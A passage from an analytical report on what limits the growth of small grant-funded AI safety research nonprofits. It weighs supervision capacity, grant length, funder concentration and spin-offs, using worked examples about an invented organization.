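These limits can also cause one another. In the interviewees' account, organizations have high standards because they lack supervisors, and they rely on references because they can't risk mistakes. A funder could test this by paying for an extra research manager at several organizations that say they are full. If they then hired juniors they would previously have rejected, and the juniors did well, supervision was probably the limit. If the posts stayed empty, the funder should look more closely at how those organizations choose people.

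## How well each theory fits a small grant-funded research nonprofit

Most of these theories come from businesses. A research nonprofit of five or twenty people differs from a business in its output, funding and size, but a theory can still apply to it if the condition the theory depends on holds.

| Theory | Condition it depends on | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks's law | The work has a due date, and people can't divide it freely | For some single projects, rarely for a whole group |
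| Knowledge hierarchies | Leads can solve problems that researchers can't | For code and statistics, much less for choosing questions |
| Penrose effect | Experienced managers are scarce, and profits fall when a firm grows too fast | Leads are scarce, but there are no profits |
| Stage models | Organizations develop along a shared path | Hardly at all |
| Absorptive capacity, in the sense of firms' learning | Anyone who knows enough can learn from outside work | For published research, but not for much of what AI companies and governments know |

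Brooks's law fits well when an evaluations group gets access to an unreleased AI model for four weeks and has to report before the release. On the earlier break-even figures, a new hire reduces a group's output by 0.92 of a researcher-month in the first month, so hiring somebody just for this task would leave less of it done. The law fits much less well with the field's larger deadline, the possible arrival of very powerful AI within a few years. If that is three years away, a hire who makes up for the group's lost work in eight months has another 28 months to contribute.

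The field-building nonprofit Kairos (2026) used to estimate that even the best early-career people in its programmes would take one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. It attributes most of the change to people switching careers faster, for instance by dropping out of university, so the new estimate doesn't show that new researchers learn the job faster.

Knowledge hierarchies fit best where most of the work is engineering, because there, giving a lead more time for questions reliably gets more problems solved. A lead who builds tests for AI models can usually tell a researcher why a test crashed. Questions also take up the time of a lead who studies idealized agents mathematically, but that lead may have no more idea than the researcher whether a definition will prove useful.

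Research leads closely resemble the scarce managers in Penrose's theory, but the statistical evidence for the Penrose effect covers few organizations like theirs. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues left out surviving firms that ended with fewer than 20 employees, so their data include no firms comparable to a group that does well and stays at five people, the median size for technical AI safety organizations.

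Growth rates are also less informative for a tiny group, because it can only hire whole people. A group of five that wants to grow by 7% a year has to hire one person and then nobody for about two years. It would grow by 20% and then stop, which would look like the Penrose effect even if its lead had time to spare.

At least two AI safety nonprofits have grown much faster than the 16% a year that the invented organization could sustain. Kairos went from 3 people to 12 during 2026 and aims for 18 by the end of the year. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, went from 6 to 20 in six months, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. However, neither is mainly a research group, and outside mentors supervise the researchers in Kairos's largest programme.

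Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will be a better test. It is roughly tripling its capacity, and Coefficient Giving has recommended a $68 million grant to it over three years. At 16% a year, tripling its staff would take more than seven years. If Epoch triples its staff in three years and its work doesn't get worse, either it will have found leads elsewhere or the assumptions behind the 16% are too pessimistic.

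Stage models fit worst. In Churchill and Lewis's first two stages, a business finds customers and then covers its costs, but Resolution, the new alignment organization, started with a $160 million grant and did not need customers. A new group can also have payroll and accounts from its first day by using a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives grants on the group's behalf and handles its administration for a fee.

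A group can read any published paper, but some outside knowledge never gets published. MATS Research reports that people outside the leading AI companies can't study how safety methods are built into commercial models. It also reports that much knowledge of how governments work is tacit, so people have to learn it on the job. Cohen and Levinthal's remedy, doing more research of one's own, wouldn't help much in either case. The group would need to hire someone from one of those companies or a government, or send someone to work there.

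### Hiring without a profit signal

A nonprofit has to judge a hire's value from the research itself because it has no profits to measure. A small group also produces too few results for counting them to help much.

Suppose each researcher in the invented organization produces one solid result a year on average, and results arrive independently of one another. Sixteen researchers would average 16 results a year, but chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about 4 (the square root of 16). Four more researchers would raise the average to 20. If the director compared one year before the hires with one year after, there would be more than a one-in-four chance that the larger group produced no more than the smaller one did. If the newcomers contributed nothing, output would still appear to rise almost half the time. To tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence, the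 director would need about nine years of records before the hires and nine after.

This is harder when researchers disagree about what counts as progress. A stricter judge might accept only 6 of the 16 results because she thinks the others address the wrong problem. By her count, the same hires raise the average from 6 to 7.5 results a year, and she would need records covering 24 years before the hires and 24 years after to detect the change.

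A group could therefore grow well past its useful size without anyone noticing, especially if grants are easy to get and a larger staff brings prestige. It could also stop growing too early, because the leads notice the time they spend helping a newcomer, whereas the newcomer's best work may come two years later and be hard to recognize.

The nearest equivalent to revenue is the renewal of a grant, which reflects a funder's opinion of the group's work. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He argues that one programme officer's decision can virtually determine whether a grantee survives. The opinion of an officer who judges research well may be a better guide than a count of papers, but any blind spot she has will mislead every group she funds in the same way.

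### Grants that end before the hire pays off

The length of a grant affects whether hiring is worthwhile at all. Suppose a group takes three months to recruit someone, who then leaves when the grant ends. On the earlier break-even assumptions, the net gain in researcher-months would be:

| | Nine months of work (one-year grant) | Twenty-one months of work (two-year grant) |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | +0.75 | +12.0 |
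| Ramp-up and teaching take twice as long | −4.1 | +3.8 |

Doubling the length of the grant multiplies the gain by sixteen in the base case and turns a loss into a gain in the slower case. Some established groups now have multi-year grants. Kairos has $50 million for two years, and Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. New groups often get less time. BlueDot Impact's seed grants, for example, last 6 to 12 months, although groups can then apply to other funders for more.

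Groups also can't predict how much money will be available. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended about $63 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public records show only $1.2 million for 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

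Having several funders reduces the risk of sudden collapse. If each funder has a 10% chance of not renewing, a group with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. With three equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance of losing at least a third of the budget rises to 27%. Funders who watch one another's decisions provide less protection than this calculation suggests. A group with three funders also has to write three sets of applications and reports. If each set takes 0.05 of a lead's year, three take 0.15, as much as supervising one settled researcher.

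Research on other nonprofits gives only limited guidance on this. Kelley, Senbet and colleagues (2025), in *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding*, examined 175 organizations and found that 74% got at least half their revenue from one category, such as government or foundations. Bridgespan (2024) studied 297 nonprofits founded since 1990 that had passed $50 million in annual revenue and found that over 90% had a dominant revenue category. That sample leaves out organizations that followed the same strategy and stayed small or closed. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity*, which used data from 1998 to 2003, also favours concentrating revenue over diversifying it.

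An organization can specialize in one category of funder and still have many funders. Kelley and colleagues point out that organizations relying on foundations often work hard to attract many of them. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, based on a review of decades of research, concludes that the results conflict. An AI safety group can reasonably specialize in raising money from foundations, but none of this research shows that it's safe to depend on just one. Lewars wants more large funders for this reason. He runs an advisory service for donors and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

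Administration is another cost that donors often dislike paying for. The Foresight Institute's latest call for AI projects, for example, capped overhead at 10% of a grant. Suppose a group spends an average of $150,000 per person, and an operations manager costs the same as a researcher. The manager would take up 5% of the budget in a group of twenty, but 20% in a group of five. Under a 10% cap, the smaller group couldn't afford the manager, so its lead would do the administration. A fiscal sponsor solves much of this problem by spreading the cost of administration over many small groups.

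### What happened after very large gifts

Some funders worry that a large gift will overwhelm the recipient. The philanthropist MacKenzie Scott has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 nonprofits, with few conditions and no spending deadline. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 813 recipients. The median gift was $5 million and equalled 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

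In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Research Shows MacKenzie Scott's Large, Unrestricted Gifts Create Sustained Impact for Nonprofits* (2025), more than 80% of recipients reported no challenges with receiving or using the money. Only 7% expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what the gift had paid for, although 60% of foundation leaders named such funding cliffs as the greatest drawback of Scott's approach.

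Most recipients planned to spread the money over several years. A gift of 77% of the annual budget, spent over four years, raises annual spending by about 19%, so these organizations may never have come near a limit on how fast they could grow. Scott's team also chose nonprofits with stable finances and experienced leaders. The median respondent had 50 staff, and only 8% described themselves as research organizations. The Center has received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. The survey is good evidence that large gifts needn't cause damage if recipients can spend them slowly, but much weaker evidence about a research group trying to triple in size in two or three years.

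### Unsettled research can need more supervision or less

In a preparadigmatic field, researchers often get stuck and can't look up the answer. Each might need 0.27 of a lead's year, as in the earlier example of a new research question, where that much demand overloaded the four leads.

Unsettled research might also need less coordination. Suppose 16 experienced researchers each pursue their own approach to a mathematical problem. They share no code, so they can't break one another's work, and they don't need weekly meetings to agree on next steps. If each researcher needs two hours a week with a lead, or 0.05 of the lead's working year, four leads could support 80 researchers if they spent all their time on it.

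Which effect is stronger depends on whom the group hires. If 9 of the 16 researchers needed 0.05 of a lead's year each and the other 7 needed 0.27 each, the total would be 2.34 lead-years, almost the same as the 2.4 assumed for the ordinary case. So a little over half the staff would have to be highly independent to offset the extra help the others need.

Few groups seem to be like that. In a reply to a reader, MATS Research said that most organizations have a single founder with a new research agenda, and that everyone else works on that agenda. Researchers who can choose good questions and catch their own mistakes are also nearly qualified to be leads, so a group that relies on them is competing for the same scarce people. And if they need almost nothing from one another, individual grants might serve them just as well as jobs in a large organization. The claim that unsettled research needs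 little coordination is therefore a better argument for funding more independent researchers than for enlarging a group.

### Adding people to the field without enlarging a group

Funders can add people to the field by starting new organizations when the existing ones are full. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Halcyon Futures, which incubates new groups, says it has helped launch 30 organizations and companies. Kairos plans to launch an incubator in early 2027.

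New organizations also need leads. Suppose two leads and eight researchers leave the invented organization to form their own group. Together, the two groups still have 1.6 spare lead-years. If setting up the new group takes half a year of one lead's time, the two groups can hire two people in total that year, whereas the original organization could have hired four.

A spin-off can still help if it creates leads out of people who wouldn't otherwise have become one. A researcher who might have waited years for promotion may have to lead straight away, whether or not they are ready. Others may be willing to found a group but not to join someone else's. Coefficient Giving thinks many potential founders now work at the leading AI companies. Moving them would add leads to the nonprofits, but the field would gain less if they already supervised safety research at the companies.

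The possibility of spin-offs also gives a group less reason to train leads, just as employers have less reason to pay for general training. An organization might spend half a year of a lead's time preparing someone who then leaves to found a competitor. It therefore makes sense for funders who support both groups to pay for this training directly.

Regranting, in which a funder lets outsiders decide where some of its money goes, gets money out faster but doesn't add anyone who can supervise a researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, has about 40 people who can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Regranting may even use up supervisors' time. In 2026 the fund also asked nine outside organizations, including FAR.AI, for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. Lewars expects a similar problem if donors set up new grantmaking organizations, because the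 new ones may recruit senior grantmakers from existing organizations.

Fellowships can add many people because they take little of each mentor's time. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people in the current round of SPAR, its part-time research programme. If 500 people each get an hour of mentoring a week for twelve weeks, mentors spend 6,000 hours in total, or between three and four lead-years. Employing the same 500 as junior researchers would take 200 lead-years, at the invented organization's rate of 0.40 lead-years each.

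The shortage of leads could become large when fellowships end. At the same rate, employing all of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 would take 800 to 1,000 lead-years. Many of them will go elsewhere or need less help. But the field's entire workforce was about 1,100 at the last full tally, and although that count is probably too low, few of those people are leads.

### Which limit binds first

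A limit binds if relaxing it would let the organization hire more people. In the invented organization, the leads' time is the binding limit in every year, but for different reasons. In the first year, the main reason is that newcomers need teaching. If they needed only ordinary supervision, the leads could take on ten instead of four.

By the start of the third year, the organization has 22 researchers, whose ordinary supervision takes 3.3 of the 4 lead-years. It can hire only one more person that year. Even if teaching took no time, it could add only four before supervision filled all of the leads' time, so by then it mainly needs another lead.

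The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. It counts only whole people, and the outside lead still needs half a year of learning and half a year of colleagues' help.

| | Researchers hired in year 1 | Researchers hired in year 3 | Total staff after 3 years | Most researchers the leads can supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 | 1 | 27 | 26 |
| Leads keep a quarter of their time for research | 1 | 0 | 22 | 20 |
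| New hires need half as much help | 8 | 3 | 36 | 37 |
| Leads prepare one researcher to become a lead in year 1 | 2 | 3 | 31 | 33 |
| One lead joins from outside at the start | 4 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| Everyone needs 0.27 of a lead's year | 0 | 0 | 20 | 14 |

Hiring people who can work more independently helps most in the first year, if the organization can find eight of them. Preparing a lead slows hiring at first but helps later, as it did in the earlier calculation.

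Money could limit hiring before supervision does. At the earlier figure of $150,000 a researcher, an organization with $300,000 a year to spare could hire only two. In the base case, annual payroll rises by more than $1 million over three years. If the grant paying for this growth ended then, the organization would have to shrink, however much time its leads had to supervise. Fundraising can also take time away from supervision. If one of the four leads spent half the first year raising money, the organization could hire two people that year instead of four.

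The number of first-year hires ranges from none to eight, so the base figure of four is only a rough guide for a director. The slowdown is more robust, since the organization hires fewer people in the third year than in the first in every case where it hires anyone and keeps four leads. An extra lead always raises the size limit, by ten researchers if each needs 0.10 of a lead's year and by between three and four if each needs 0.27. Communication overhead is never the first limit on growth in these cases, as long as people work in small teams.

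These results depend on leads being hard to replace. If researchers could provide half of all supervision and teaching without loss of quality, the four leads would have time for 14 newcomers in the first year. This would take four person-years of the researchers' time, and the organization would probably run out of money, good candidates or worthwhile projects before it ran out of supervision. A director could test whether researchers can supervise this well by having two or three experienced ones each supervise a newcomer for six months, then having a lead check the newcomers' work.
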